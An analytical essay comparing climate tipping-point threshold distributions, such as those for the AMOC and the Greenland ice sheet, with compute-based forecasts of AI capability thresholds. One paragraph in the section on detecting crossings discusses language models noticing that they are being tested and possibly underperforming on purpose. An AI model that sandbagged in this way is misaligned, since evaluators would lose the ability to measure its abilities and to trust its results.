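# Climate tipping-point threshold distributions as a model for forecasting AI capability thresholds

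## Background: uncertain thresholds in climate science and AI forecasting

A threshold distribution is a probability distribution over the unknown level of a driving variable at which some change occurs. In climate science, the driving variable is global warming since pre-industrial times, and scientists use threshold distributions to describe, for example, how much warming would make the Greenland ice sheet certain to melt away. In AI forecasting, the driving variable is usually some measure of computing power. Some forecasters use threshold distributions to describe how much computing power a developer would need to reach a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of AI ability such as automating AI research.

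In both fields the driving variable rises fairly predictably. Current climate policies are projected to lead to about 2.6 °C of warming by the end of the century, with a range of 1.7 to 3.0 °C, according to *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks*. The computing power used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 figures in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. But nobody knows how much warming will trigger a given tipping point, or how much computing power will produce a given AI capability. A forecast therefore needs both a probability distribution for the threshold and a projection of the driving variable over time, called a path.

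### Tipping elements

Most of the climate vocabulary comes from Lenton, Held and colleagues (2008), in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*. They introduced the term "tipping element" for a large part of the Earth system that may pass a tipping point, a critical level at which a tiny push can change the state or the course of the whole. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, restate the formal definition like this:

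$$|F(\rho \ge \rho_c + \delta\rho \mid T) - F(\rho_c \mid T)| \ge \hat{F} > 0$$

Here $\rho$ is the driving variable and $\rho_c$ its critical level. $F$ is the feature of interest, such as the volume of an ice sheet, and $T$ is how long one waits before measuring it. The system has a tipping point at $\rho_c$ if exceeding that level by a very small amount, $\delta\rho$, makes a difference to $F$ of at least $\hat{F}$ after time $T$. Researchers have to choose $T$ and $\hat{F}$, so even the formal definition leaves room for judgement about what counts as tipping.

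As Greenland's ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, so it melts faster. Past some level of warming, this feedback continues even if the climate warms no further. The ice holds enough water to raise the sea by more than 7 metres, but the melting would probably take several hundred years to a millennium, according to *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management*. Triggering, which means crossing the threshold so that the change has begun or become inevitable, can therefore happen centuries before the change is complete.

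The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. The water cools at high latitudes, grows denser and sinks, which helps keep the circulation going. Warming and fresh water from rivers and melting glaciers both make seawater less dense, and enough of either could stop the sinking. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's summary of the 2008 paper placed the danger zone at 3 to 5 °C of global warming. The consequences it listed included a disrupted North Atlantic current, higher seas around the North Atlantic and a shifted tropical rain belt.

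Greenland and the AMOC are also the two tipping elements that researchers have studied most, according to *Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, which covers 20,736 research records from 2000 to 2025 on 14 elements. The abrupt thaw of northern permafrost received comparatively little attention, although its estimated threshold is relatively low.

### Training compute

The AI equivalent of a temperature scale is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Training a modern AI system means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, which can number in the billions, until the system fits its data. Each arithmetic operation is called a FLOP (short for "floating point operation"), while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second.

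An NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 3 × 10^22 per year, according to figures in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). The largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate in July 2026, for the language model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. About 17,000 H100s running at full speed would take a year to perform that much computation.

Forecasters usually count compute in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP is two OOM, and growing fivefold a year is 0.7 OOM a year.

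A raw count of training compute misses part of the progress, because better algorithms get the same result from less arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this by counting the compute an older method would need for the same result. If a new method halves the arithmetic, a run of 10^26 FLOP counts as 2 × 10^26 effective FLOP. The studies behind *GATE* found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves roughly every 9 to 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that effective compute for language models grew about 22-billion-fold in the decade after 2014, or a little over ten orders of magnitude. Slightly under two-thirds of that growth came from more physical compute.

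The correction for better algorithms is less certain than the count it adjusts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the measured gain from better algorithms depends strongly on the size of the training run and on which older method is used for comparison. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains to two changes: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a new balance between model size and training data. Both improve efficiency more at larger scale, so the same idea can help a developer with a huge budget much more than one with a small budget.

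### Reading a threshold distribution

A cumulative curve is the simplest way to draw a threshold distribution. The driving variable runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve at any level $x$ is the probability that the threshold lies at or below that level:

$$G(x) = P(\text{threshold} \le x)$$

Suppose a hypothetical ice sheet has a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 °C and 3 °C of warming. The probability of crossing it then rises in a straight line from 0% at 1 °C to 100% at 3 °C. It is 35% at 1.7 °C, the low end of the range for current policies, and 80% at 2.6 °C, the central estimate. The difference comes entirely from the amount of warming.

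A hypothetical capability works the same way. Suppose its threshold is equally likely to fall within any of the ten OOM between 10^26 and 10^36 FLOP. The curve then reaches 20% at 10^28 FLOP and 50% at 10^31. Each OOM adds ten percentage points, even though going from 10^30 to 10^31 takes a hundred times as much additional compute as going from 10^28 to 10^29. If compute grew by 0.7 OOM a year, it would go from 10^28 to 10^31 in a little over four years. At half that pace it would take more than eight, so a forecaster with the same beliefs about the capability would give quite different dates.

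Actual threshold distributions are less tidy than these, with a bulge and a long tail. The path is also uncertain, so a full calculation averages the height of the curve over the possible paths.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A driver with a broken fuel gauge who wonders whether the car will get home without a long delay faces two kinds of uncertainty. The driver doesn't know how much petrol is in the tank, but the amount is fixed and a dipstick would show it. Uncertainty about a fixed but unknown value is called epistemic. The driver also doesn't know when the traffic lights will change. If the driver repeated the trip with the same amount of petrol, it would last just as far, but the lights would change at different times. Uncertainty about an outcome that would vary between identical runs is called aleatory.

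Threshold distributions mostly express epistemic uncertainty. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* uses "epistemic" to describe uncertainty about the unknown boundary value for a tipping element, and treats variation in a boundary from place to place separately.

The distinction affects what a probability means. A probability of 20% at 10^28 FLOP means the forecaster sees a one-in-five chance that this much compute is enough, not that one in five training runs of that size would succeed. If the uncertainty is purely epistemic, ten identical runs would either all reach the capability or all fall short, so after seeing the first, the forecaster would learn nothing more from the other nine.

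Real cases involve both uncertainty about fixed but unknown quantities and uncertainty from chance. Fang and colleagues describe noise-induced tipping, in which random fluctuations such as year-to-year climate variability push a system from one stable state to another. In AI, the year in which someone finds a better training method seems to depend more on chance than on a fixed quantity that hasn't been measured. It isn't clear how far one curve can represent both kinds of uncertainty without misleading readers.

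### How the two methods arose

*Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* recounts that scientists have recognised the risk of a West Antarctic tipping point since the 1970s, and that by 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, counted large-scale discontinuities among its "reasons for concern". Over the same decades, ice cores and sea-floor sediments showed that the climate had changed abruptly in the past.

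The 2008 paper gave this scattered work a common definition and a ranked list of nine tipping elements. Lenton and colleagues drew on a literature review, a workshop of 36 climate scientists in Berlin in October 2005, and an expert elicitation, which is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or other judgements from specialists, in this case 52 of them. They sorted the elements by sensitivity to warming and by uncertainty about the underlying physics. They judged the Greenland ice sheet and Arctic summer sea ice to be the most sensitive, with the smallest uncertainty, and the AMOC to be less sensitive, with intermediate uncertainty. A 2009 study led by Elmar Kriegler, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, then estimated probabilities of triggering tipping elements.

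The list has changed a good deal since. Tandon (2022) reported in *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger 'multiple' tipping points* that a reassessment led by David McKay that year has 16 elements. It leaves out Arctic summer sea ice, one of the two entries with the smallest uncertainty in 2008, because the loss of that ice does not sustain itself. Part of the reason is that McKay's team put more weight on self-sustaining change when they defined a tipping point, but the omission is still an awkward precedent for relying on experts' stated confidence.

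McKay called the new assessment "inevitably subjective". It rates the collapse of the Greenland ice sheet as "possible" from 0.8 °C, a level that warming had already passed. Sebastian Bathiany, a climate researcher who was not involved, told Tandon that readers should not treat its coloured likelihood bars as a statistical assessment, because he considered the uncertainties too large for quantitative statements. If he is right, there are no good grounds for drawing probability curves for the thresholds, even wide ones.

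The idea that AI would make large advances once computers passed certain levels of power is older than the methods now in use. *GATE* traces it to Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and Ray Kurzweil. Compute-based forecasting took its present form around 2020, when researchers published influential scaling laws, simple formulas that predict an AI system's performance from the resources used to train it. That July, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain and its evolution as reference points for a probability distribution over the FLOP needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains, this split the question of when such AI will arrive into how much compute it needs and when somebody can afford that much. Trends in prices, spending and algorithms help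 forecast affordability, but the compute requirement has no trend to extrapolate, so it needs a threshold distribution.

A March 2026 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast described Cotra's work as the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. According to the episode, most of the forecast's assumptions had held up well, but its headline date, centred on the 2050s, was about twenty years too late.

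### Earlier comparisons

Several writers have compared climate tipping points with AI, mostly for purposes other than modeling AI capability thresholds. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* compares the two public debates, both of which focus on a point of no return. One forum post plots onset dates for several climate tipping points on the same timeline as a forecast for artificial general intelligence with a median of 2033. The timeline is in calendar years, so it does not show levels of warming or compute. It also compares the earliest reported climate dates with a full distribution for AI, which makes climate change look faster than a like-for-like chart would.

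Economists have come closer to using a shared method for climate and AI. The DICE model, which William Nordhaus developed in the 1990s, combines a model of economic growth with a small climate model. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming damages production. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) ranks DICE as the most influential integrated assessment model of climate and the economy. *GATE* applies the same form of model to AI and also calls it an integrated assessment model. In GATE, investment buys effective compute, which determines the share of work tasks that AI can automate. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in compute.

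The basic version of DICE is deterministic, as *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) points out, and modellers have to extend it to handle random shocks. GATE, by contrast, has an optional module in which investors are unsure how much compute automation requires and revise their beliefs as results come in, which is close to a threshold distribution with updating. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) combines climate and AI modelling more literally by adding an AI sector to DICE, but it studies AI's effect on emissions and climate damage, not capability thresholds.

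The two risks differ in several ways, but the methods can still be compared. An ice sheet takes centuries to melt after crossing its threshold, whereas a developer can copy and deploy a trained AI model as soon as training ends. Governments have agreed to try to hold warming below the levels where tipping becomes likely, while AI companies spend heavily to reach new capabilities sooner.

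## What counts as a threshold in each field

The formal definition of a tipping point requires only that a tiny change in the driving variable eventually makes a large difference. Climate scientists usually also want a mechanism. In *Status of Earth system tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) look for feedback loops that sustain a change once a system has passed a threshold and carry the system into a different state. A capability threshold in AI is the amount of compute at which AI systems reach a level of performance that someone has chosen, and it requires no such mechanism.

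### Feedback, two stable states and hysteresis

A short equation is enough to show how a tipping point works:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3 - f$$

Here $x$ is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean circulation on an arbitrary scale, and $f$ is the forcing that pushes $x$ down. The system rests wherever the right-hand side is zero, which with no forcing is at $x = 1$, $x = 0$ and $x = -1$. The system returns to the stable states at 1 and −1 after a small push, but a small push away from the unstable state at 0 sends it to one of the stable ones.

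Suppose the system starts at 1 and the forcing slowly increases. The upper stable state moves down while the unstable state moves up towards it. They merge at $x \approx 0.58$, when $f$ reaches about 0.385, and beyond that point neither exists. The system then falls to the only remaining stable state, at about −1.15. Mathematicians call this merging a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation, and the tipping point is the level of forcing at which it happens.

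Reducing the forcing to just below 0.385 does not bring the system back, because the lower state is still stable there and remains stable even at $f = 0$, where the system started in the upper state. The system jumps back up only when $f$ falls to −0.385, where the lower state disappears in its own fold. Between the two folds, the system's state depends on its history as well as the forcing, a property called hysteresis.

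In the AMOC, the feedback comes from salt. The current carries salty water north, and salt makes water denser, which helps it sink. A weaker current brings less salt, so the northern water becomes lighter and the current weakens further. Henry Stommel identified this feedback in 1961 in a model with only two boxes of water (van Westen, Vanderborght and Dijkstra, 2025, *A saddle-node bifurcation may be causing the AMOC collapse*).

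Hysteresis also appears in a much more detailed climate model. In *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (2023), researchers slowly increased and then reduced the flow of fresh water into the North Atlantic over 4,400 simulated years. The AMOC collapsed when the flow reached about 0.525 sverdrups (1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second). It recovered only after the flow had fallen about 0.4 Sv below that.

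Van Westen and colleagues then held the flow in the same model at 0.48 Sv for 500 years, from two starting points. The AMOC collapsed when they started partway through the steady increase, but not when they started from a run that had already settled at 0.465 Sv. Two outcomes under the same forcing are what one would expect near a fold, although 500 years may be too short to prove that both end states are permanent.

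### Greenland's melt-elevation feedback

An ice sheet keeps its size when each year's snowfall replaces the ice lost to melting and icebergs. Warming upsets this balance, and the surface melts faster as it sinks into warmer air. Air is roughly 6 °C warmer for each kilometre of descent, so a surface that has sunk by 500 metres sits in air about 3 °C warmer, even if the global climate has stopped changing. Under mild warming, the ice sheet can shrink somewhat and reach a new balance. The threshold is the level of warming beyond which it can't. Once the surface has sunk below a critical height, collapse becomes inevitable even if the warming stops or reverses, according to Armstrong McKay and colleagues.

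Greenland's other stable state has little or no ice. Without the ice sheet, the surface would be much lower and warmer, so each winter's snow would melt in summer. A climate that could preserve the existing ice might therefore be too warm to grow it back. The whole sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 7 metres. In one model that Armstrong McKay and colleagues cite, once the southern ice has lost enough to raise sea level by 0.4 metres, full regrowth would take tens of thousands of years and require greenhouse gas levels below pre-industrial ones.

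Geological evidence also supports this sensitivity. The ice sheet survived many of the warm periods between ice ages, but it partly collapsed between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago. It may have collapsed more fully around 400,000 years ago, when the world was perhaps 2 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. The earlier period may have been only slightly hotter, but it lasted longer, which probably explains the greater loss. Time above the threshold matters as well as peak temperature.

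Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimate that a full collapse of the ice would take 1,000 to 10,000 years. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* gives a shorter range, from several hundred years to a millennium. On either estimate, the people who triggered the collapse would die before it was complete.

### Lines on a scale of performance

Suppose a forecaster defines a capability threshold as a score of 90% on some test of research skill. If she lowers the required score to 80%, AI will reach the threshold with less compute, although nothing about AI has changed. Climate scientists have some similar freedom in deciding which changes are large enough to call tipping, but they can't choose the temperature at which Greenland's ice sheet can no longer gain as much ice as it loses.

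Capability thresholds also usually lack a second stable state. Greenland at a given temperature can be icy or bare, depending on its history, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP with a given method should produce about the same model whether the developer's previous run was larger or smaller.

An AI capability, like a climate tipping point, can be hard to undo. A trained model is a file that keeps working after its developer cuts spending on compute, and published methods remain available. A forecaster in either field might therefore care mostly about the first time a threshold is crossed. The AI capability persists because people keep a copy of the model, whereas a feedback in the climate system keeps lost ice from returning.

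Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models dangerous AI thresholds as folds. In the model, an AI system stays in a safe state until some parameter passes a critical value, then jumps to a harmful state. Perrier does not specify the parameter, but suggests compute, data or the intensity of attacks on the system, among other things. Perrier assumes the fold exists and presents no data to show it. The example formula also does not quite fit this description, because it has no stable state on the side of the threshold where Perrier puts the safe state.

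### When identical oceans end up in different states

The equation for $x$ has an exact tipping point because nothing in it is random. But year-to-year variation in the ocean and atmosphere can determine whether a current collapses. For *AMOC Stability in GISS-E2-1-G* (2022), Romanou, Rind and colleagues ran a NASA climate model ten times under the same middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, changing only the starting conditions. After 400 years, the AMOC was still running in eight simulations and had shut down in two. The researchers, who published their full study in 2023, traced the split to chance variations in how sea ice drifted and melted in the Irminger Sea, off south-east Greenland.

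No single level of emissions or warming separates the eight runs from the two. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) point out in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the AMOC could still be a tipping element in such a model without having a tipping point at a definite level of forcing.

A simpler climate model has the same problem even when the forcing changes very slowly. In *Noise-shaped hysteresis cycles of the AMOC under increasing CO2 forcing*, Cini, Zappa and colleagues (2025) raised carbon dioxide by 0.2 parts per million (ppm) a year in three runs with almost identical starting points. The AMOC collapsed at levels between 550 and 700 ppm. In one run, it recovered at a higher carbon dioxide level than the one at which it had collapsed, the reverse of ordinary hysteresis.

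The same researchers held carbon dioxide fixed and ran five copies of the model at each of four levels. The copies diverged at 594, 634 and 674 ppm, but at 714 ppm all five lost the AMOC. In this model, the outcome depends on chance within a band of carbon dioxide levels, and collapse looks certain above it.

Börner, Mehling and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of the Atlantic overturning circulation*, studied a version of the same model and called such a band a "tipping window". They found that the strong state can lose stability without the AMOC collapsing at once. The circulation may stay near its old state for centuries, and small differences determine when it leaves. They suggest that this also explains the split in the NASA model.

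The speed of warming can matter as much as the amount. Van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide at three different rates:

| Rise in carbon dioxide | What happened to the AMOC |
|---|---|
| 0.5 ppm a year | Stable up to 5.5 °C of warming |
| 2.5 ppm a year | Began to collapse at 2.02 °C |
| 5.0 ppm a year | Began to collapse at 1.99 °C |

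Atmospheric CO2 is currently rising by about 2.6 ppm a year. In the slow run, the surface and the deep ocean became lighter together, so surface water could still sink. In the fast runs, the surface became lighter first, which stopped the sinking. The temperatures may not apply to the real ocean, because the researchers added a constant 0.45 Sv of fresh water to offset a bias that makes the model's AMOC too stable. But the result is a problem for any threshold distribution defined only by the amount of warming.

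Chance and speed can also combine to cause tipping. In *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), researchers increased the flow of fresh water into a simulated AMOC over 10,000 years, and it tipped at 0.53 Sv. When they raised the flow to only 0.39 Sv in 200 years, 21% of the noisy simulations tipped.

If the real AMOC behaves like this, the probability that it collapses at warming level $x$ is no longer just the probability that a threshold lies below $x$. A more general version is:

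$$P(\text{collapse} \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \, h_i(x)$$

Each $i$ is one possible account of how the ocean works, and $w_i$ is the probability that account is correct. The function $h_i(x)$ is the share of identical Earths that would lose the AMOC at $x$ if account $i$ were correct. When every account has a sharp threshold, each $h_i$ jumps from 0 to 1 and the formula reduces to an ordinary threshold distribution. $x$ would have to describe the whole path of warming over time to account for its speed.

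Two forecasters might both give a 20% chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapses at 2 °C of warming, but for different reasons. The first thinks there is a sharp threshold, with a 20% chance of lying below 2 °C. The second is sure that a fifth of identical Earths would lose their AMOC at 2 °C. If the world stays at 2 °C for long enough and the AMOC survives, the first forecaster can rule out thresholds below 2 °C. The second learns nothing about how the ocean works, because she already expected the AMOC to survive on four out of five Earths.

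### Emergent abilities and random seeds

AI researchers have also disagreed about sharp thresholds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, and that researchers could not have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests.

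Suppose a model scores a point only if it gets all ten digits of a sum right, and it gets each digit right with probability $p$. Its chance of a fully correct answer is $p^{10}$, which is 0.1% when $p$ is 0.5, 11% when $p$ is 0.8 and 60% when $p$ is 0.95. Steady progress on single digits looks like a sudden leap on whole answers, but a score that gave partial credit would show the steady progress.

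Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) note that by Schaeffer's own count, 8% of the test sets with sharp jumps in one large collection still looked emergent under smoother scoring. They attribute jumps to chance differences in the random seed, a number that determines a model's initial settings and the order in which it sees its training data. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they rarely find out how much the seed matters.

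Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but the most common result flipped abruptly from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model per size could have seen either a jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers measured the size of the errors instead of marking answers right or wrong, so scoring alone cannot explain the split.

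Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for a more realistic test the researchers scrambled the final layers of two small language models from the Qwen2.5 family and retrained each one 80 times. With the same mix of data, only some copies of the model with half a billion parameters learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the right format. The model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to do so reliably. This is a modest ability, and retraining a damaged model differs from training one from scratch.

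In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the second problem by using Pythia, a family of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They studied five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all the models of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared suddenly, at a point in training that varied with the seed and came earlier on average in larger models.

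They also found a likely cause. A language model's attention patterns determine which earlier words it draws on when predicting the next one, and the jump came when the model acquired the patterns the task required. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version saved just before the jump, they recovered most of the missing performance.

These results closely resemble the split AMOC runs. In both fields, identical conditions can lead to two distinct outcomes over a range of the driving variable, and the odds shift as the variable increases. So uncertainty about a capability threshold is not due only to lack of knowledge, at least for small models.

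The consequences differ because a developer can repeat a training run. If each run has a probability $p$ of producing an ability, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.2$ and ten runs, that is 89%. A forecaster who wants to know when anybody will have the ability should therefore look to the lower end of the range, if someone can afford the repeated runs. At the largest scales, a developer may be able to afford only one. Randomness may also matter less there, since success became more reliable with size in these experiments, but nobody has tested this by training a frontier model many times.

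### AI that automates AI research

The ability of AI systems to build better AI systems might be a capability threshold that works like a tipping point, since the improved systems could in turn build better ones still. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues that feedback loops like this often cause threshold effects and compares them to nuclear chain reactions.

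In a chain reaction, each neutron leads on average to $k$ more. If $k$ is below one, the reaction dies out after a total of $1/(1-k)$ neutrons for each one at the start, which is 10 when $k$ is 0.9 and 100 when $k$ is 0.99. If $k$ is above one, the reaction grows until something stops it. In AI research, $k$ would be how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. AI could improve smoothly and still produce a dramatic change as $k$ passed one.

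The supplement also cites human evolution. Human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same parts, but only humans have been to the moon. This is weak evidence about compute thresholds, since it is a single case and evolution is very different from AI development. Even according to the supplement, language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

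AI research may have no tipping point, because experiments need chips, electricity and time, which could limit progress even if AI systems have good ideas. Improvements could also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so $k$ might rise above one for a while and then fall back. If AI takes over research one task at a time, progress could speed up gradually with no obvious moment of takeoff. Models of research automation are attempts to estimate how these effects balance.

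Even if $k$ passes one, a chain reaction lacks the hysteresis of a fold. If engineers remove enough uranium to bring $k$ back below one, the reaction dies out, whereas cooling the climate back to the threshold does not restore Greenland's ice. AI research would show hysteresis if it kept speeding up under conditions that could not have started the process. This could conceivably happen if an AI that took 10^28 FLOP to train discovered methods that produce its equal with 10^26. A cut in compute that would once have prevented the takeoff would then no longer stop it.

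Unlike most capability thresholds, automated AI research has both a plausible feedback and a plausible route to hysteresis. Nobody has shown that either is strong enough. A good test would be to hold the number of chips and human researchers fixed and see whether progress still accelerated. Forecasters should also keep the capability separate from the feedback, because AI could automate most research tasks well before $k$ reached one, or push $k$ above one while people still did some of the work.

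### How researchers detect a crossing

Greenland lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022, according to Armstrong McKay and colleagues. The loss would look much the same whether or not the ice sheet had passed its threshold. If it hadn't, the melting would eventually level off, but that could take centuries to become clear. Scientists therefore have to judge whether the ice sheet has passed its threshold largely by comparing measured warming with an estimate of that threshold, so their judgement is as uncertain as the estimate.

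The AMOC poses a similar problem. In the fast-warming simulations by van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, surface water had almost stopped sinking about 100 years before the current weakened to under 5 Sv (it is about 17 Sv today). Measuring only the current's strength would have revealed the collapse late.

Researchers hope to do better with statistical early warnings. A system close to a fold should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow larger and last longer. Cini and colleagues found these signs in their three simulated collapses, but the signs were clear only when the collapse was already close. Similar trends appeared several times in a run with constant carbon dioxide, where the AMOC never collapsed.

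AI researchers can test a trained model in days and repeat the test as often as they like. But they always test it together with a setup, meaning the instructions, tools and software around it. A model might score 95% on a reasoning test with a setup adapted to it and 70% with the standard setup. If the threshold were 90%, the model would pass with the first setup and fail with the second, even though its training compute was the same.

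A forecast about a capability threshold therefore has to specify the setup. The standard setup makes models easier to compare. The best setup anyone can find is more relevant to questions about danger, because people who want to misuse a model will look for it. But users may keep finding better setups for months after training ends, so a model could cross a threshold with no additional training compute, and its developer might not know at release that it could. Ice sheets have a similar but much longer delay.

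Unlike ice sheets, AI models may also recognise that they are being tested. Some language models have produced text during safety tests saying that the situation looked like a test. This does not show that they changed their behaviour as a result, but a model that recognises a capability test could deliberately do badly on it. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacks the ability, that the test was set up poorly, or that the model underperformed on purpose. A high score is good evidence that the model has the ability, provided the answers haven't leaked into its training data.

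## The scale: global warming and effective compute

A forecaster who places a threshold on a scale has to be able to measure the world's current position on that scale. The quantity measured should also cause the change in question, and its units should mean the same thing from year to year. If they don't, the meaning of a threshold such as 3 °C or 10^28 FLOP could change even though the number stays the same.

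Global mean temperature is well measured, and its unit stays the same size over time. Several research groups calculate it independently using readings from weather stations, ships and buoys, and their estimates of total warming since the nineteenth century agree to within a tenth or two of a degree.

As a cause, temperature is less complete. Trees in the Amazon return much of the rain to the air, and the wind carries it on to fall further west, so clearing forest in the east dries out the forest that remains. Deforestation and warming therefore both push the Amazon towards dieback, in which rainforest gives way to sparser vegetation. Suppose, hypothetically, that dieback starts when

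$$W + 0.1D \ge 5$$

where $W$ is warming in °C and $D$ is the percentage of the forest that people have cleared. The warming threshold is 4 °C if they have cleared 10% and 2 °C if they have cleared 30%. Anyone who quotes a single warming threshold for the Amazon is assuming some level of deforestation.

The AMOC has a similar complication, because it responds to meltwater and the speed of warming as well as the amount of warming. But Greenland's meltwater increases as the world warms, so temperature is a fairly good proxy for it. Temperature isn't a proxy for deforestation, which depends on farming and law enforcement in South America.

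### Effective compute depends on performance

Effective compute has two factors:

$$E = C \times A$$

$C$ is physical training compute, and $A$ is algorithmic efficiency relative to some older method. A developer can count $C$ from its own records, but researchers have no direct way to measure $A$, so they usually infer it from how well the model performs.

Suppose a model trained with 2022 methods scores 60 on some test at 10^25 FLOP and that each further OOM adds ten points. In 2026 a developer uses new methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, and it scores 80. The 2022 methods would have needed 10^27 FLOP for that score, so $A$ is 100 and the new model's effective compute is 10^27.

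A forecaster who then predicts that models with 10^27 effective FLOP will score 80 on this test can't be wrong, because the score determined the effective compute. The prediction is informative only if it concerns some other ability, such as automating AI research. It then amounts to a claim that models with equal test scores are equally good at research.

Effective compute also depends on the choice of test. If the same model scored only 70 on a second test with the same 2022 curve, its effective compute would be 10^26, and the definition doesn't specify which figure is right. The forecaster can remove the obvious circularity by measuring efficiency on one set of tests and defining the threshold on another, but still has to choose the first set.

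A mercury thermometer also measures temperature through an effect, the expansion of the mercury. But the mercury is separate from the ice sheet whose melting scientists want to predict, and thermometers that use alcohol or gas give nearly the same reading. Different AI tests give much less consistent estimates of how far one model is ahead of another.

Epoch AI estimates software progress by working backwards in roughly this way. It combines a trend in capability scores with data on training compute, then uses statistics to estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software.

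### How fast the two factors grow

The growth of algorithmic efficiency is much less certain than the fivefold annual growth in physical compute. *GATE* gives a fairly narrow range of 9 to 16 months for the halving time, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives an uncertainty range of about 2 to 22 months.

| Factor | Estimate | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | Fivefold a year since 2020 | 5× | 0.7 |
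| Algorithmic efficiency (*GATE*) | Halving every 9–16 months | 1.7–2.5× | 0.2–0.4 |
| Algorithmic efficiency (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | Halving every 2–22 months | 1.5–64× | 0.2–1.8 |

Effective compute grows by 0.9 to 1.1 OOM a year with the narrower range for efficiency, so a thousandfold rise takes around three years. With the wider range, it takes between a little over one year and three and a half years.

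Both efficiency estimates rest mostly on models from before 2025. More recently, on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that compute tracks the frontier less closely than outsiders expect, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

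A rough comparison shows how large the recent gains may be. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and scored 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score at the end of 2025 was 155. A Claude model that advanced the frontier in 2026 would probably have scored at least that, with less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Part of the gap may be a difference between companies, because Grok's developer may have used extra compute to make up for less efficient methods. This comparison therefore does not give a growth rate.

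The disclosure also shows that outsiders can't measure even the physical factor well. Developers usually keep their training compute secret. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public information, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, he lowered the estimate and pointed out that McCandlish's statement was still consistent with the largest Claude models exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

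Nesov's reply also raises a smaller problem with units. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or on less precise 8-bit ones, and 8-bit arithmetic is usually about twice as fast. Two runs with the same number of FLOP can therefore differ in precision and cost.

### Gains that pretraining compute leaves out

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge body of text. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Through RL, many recent models have also learned to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they do better when users let them reason for longer. On one competition mathematics exam, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer has typically raised scores from about 20% to 80%.

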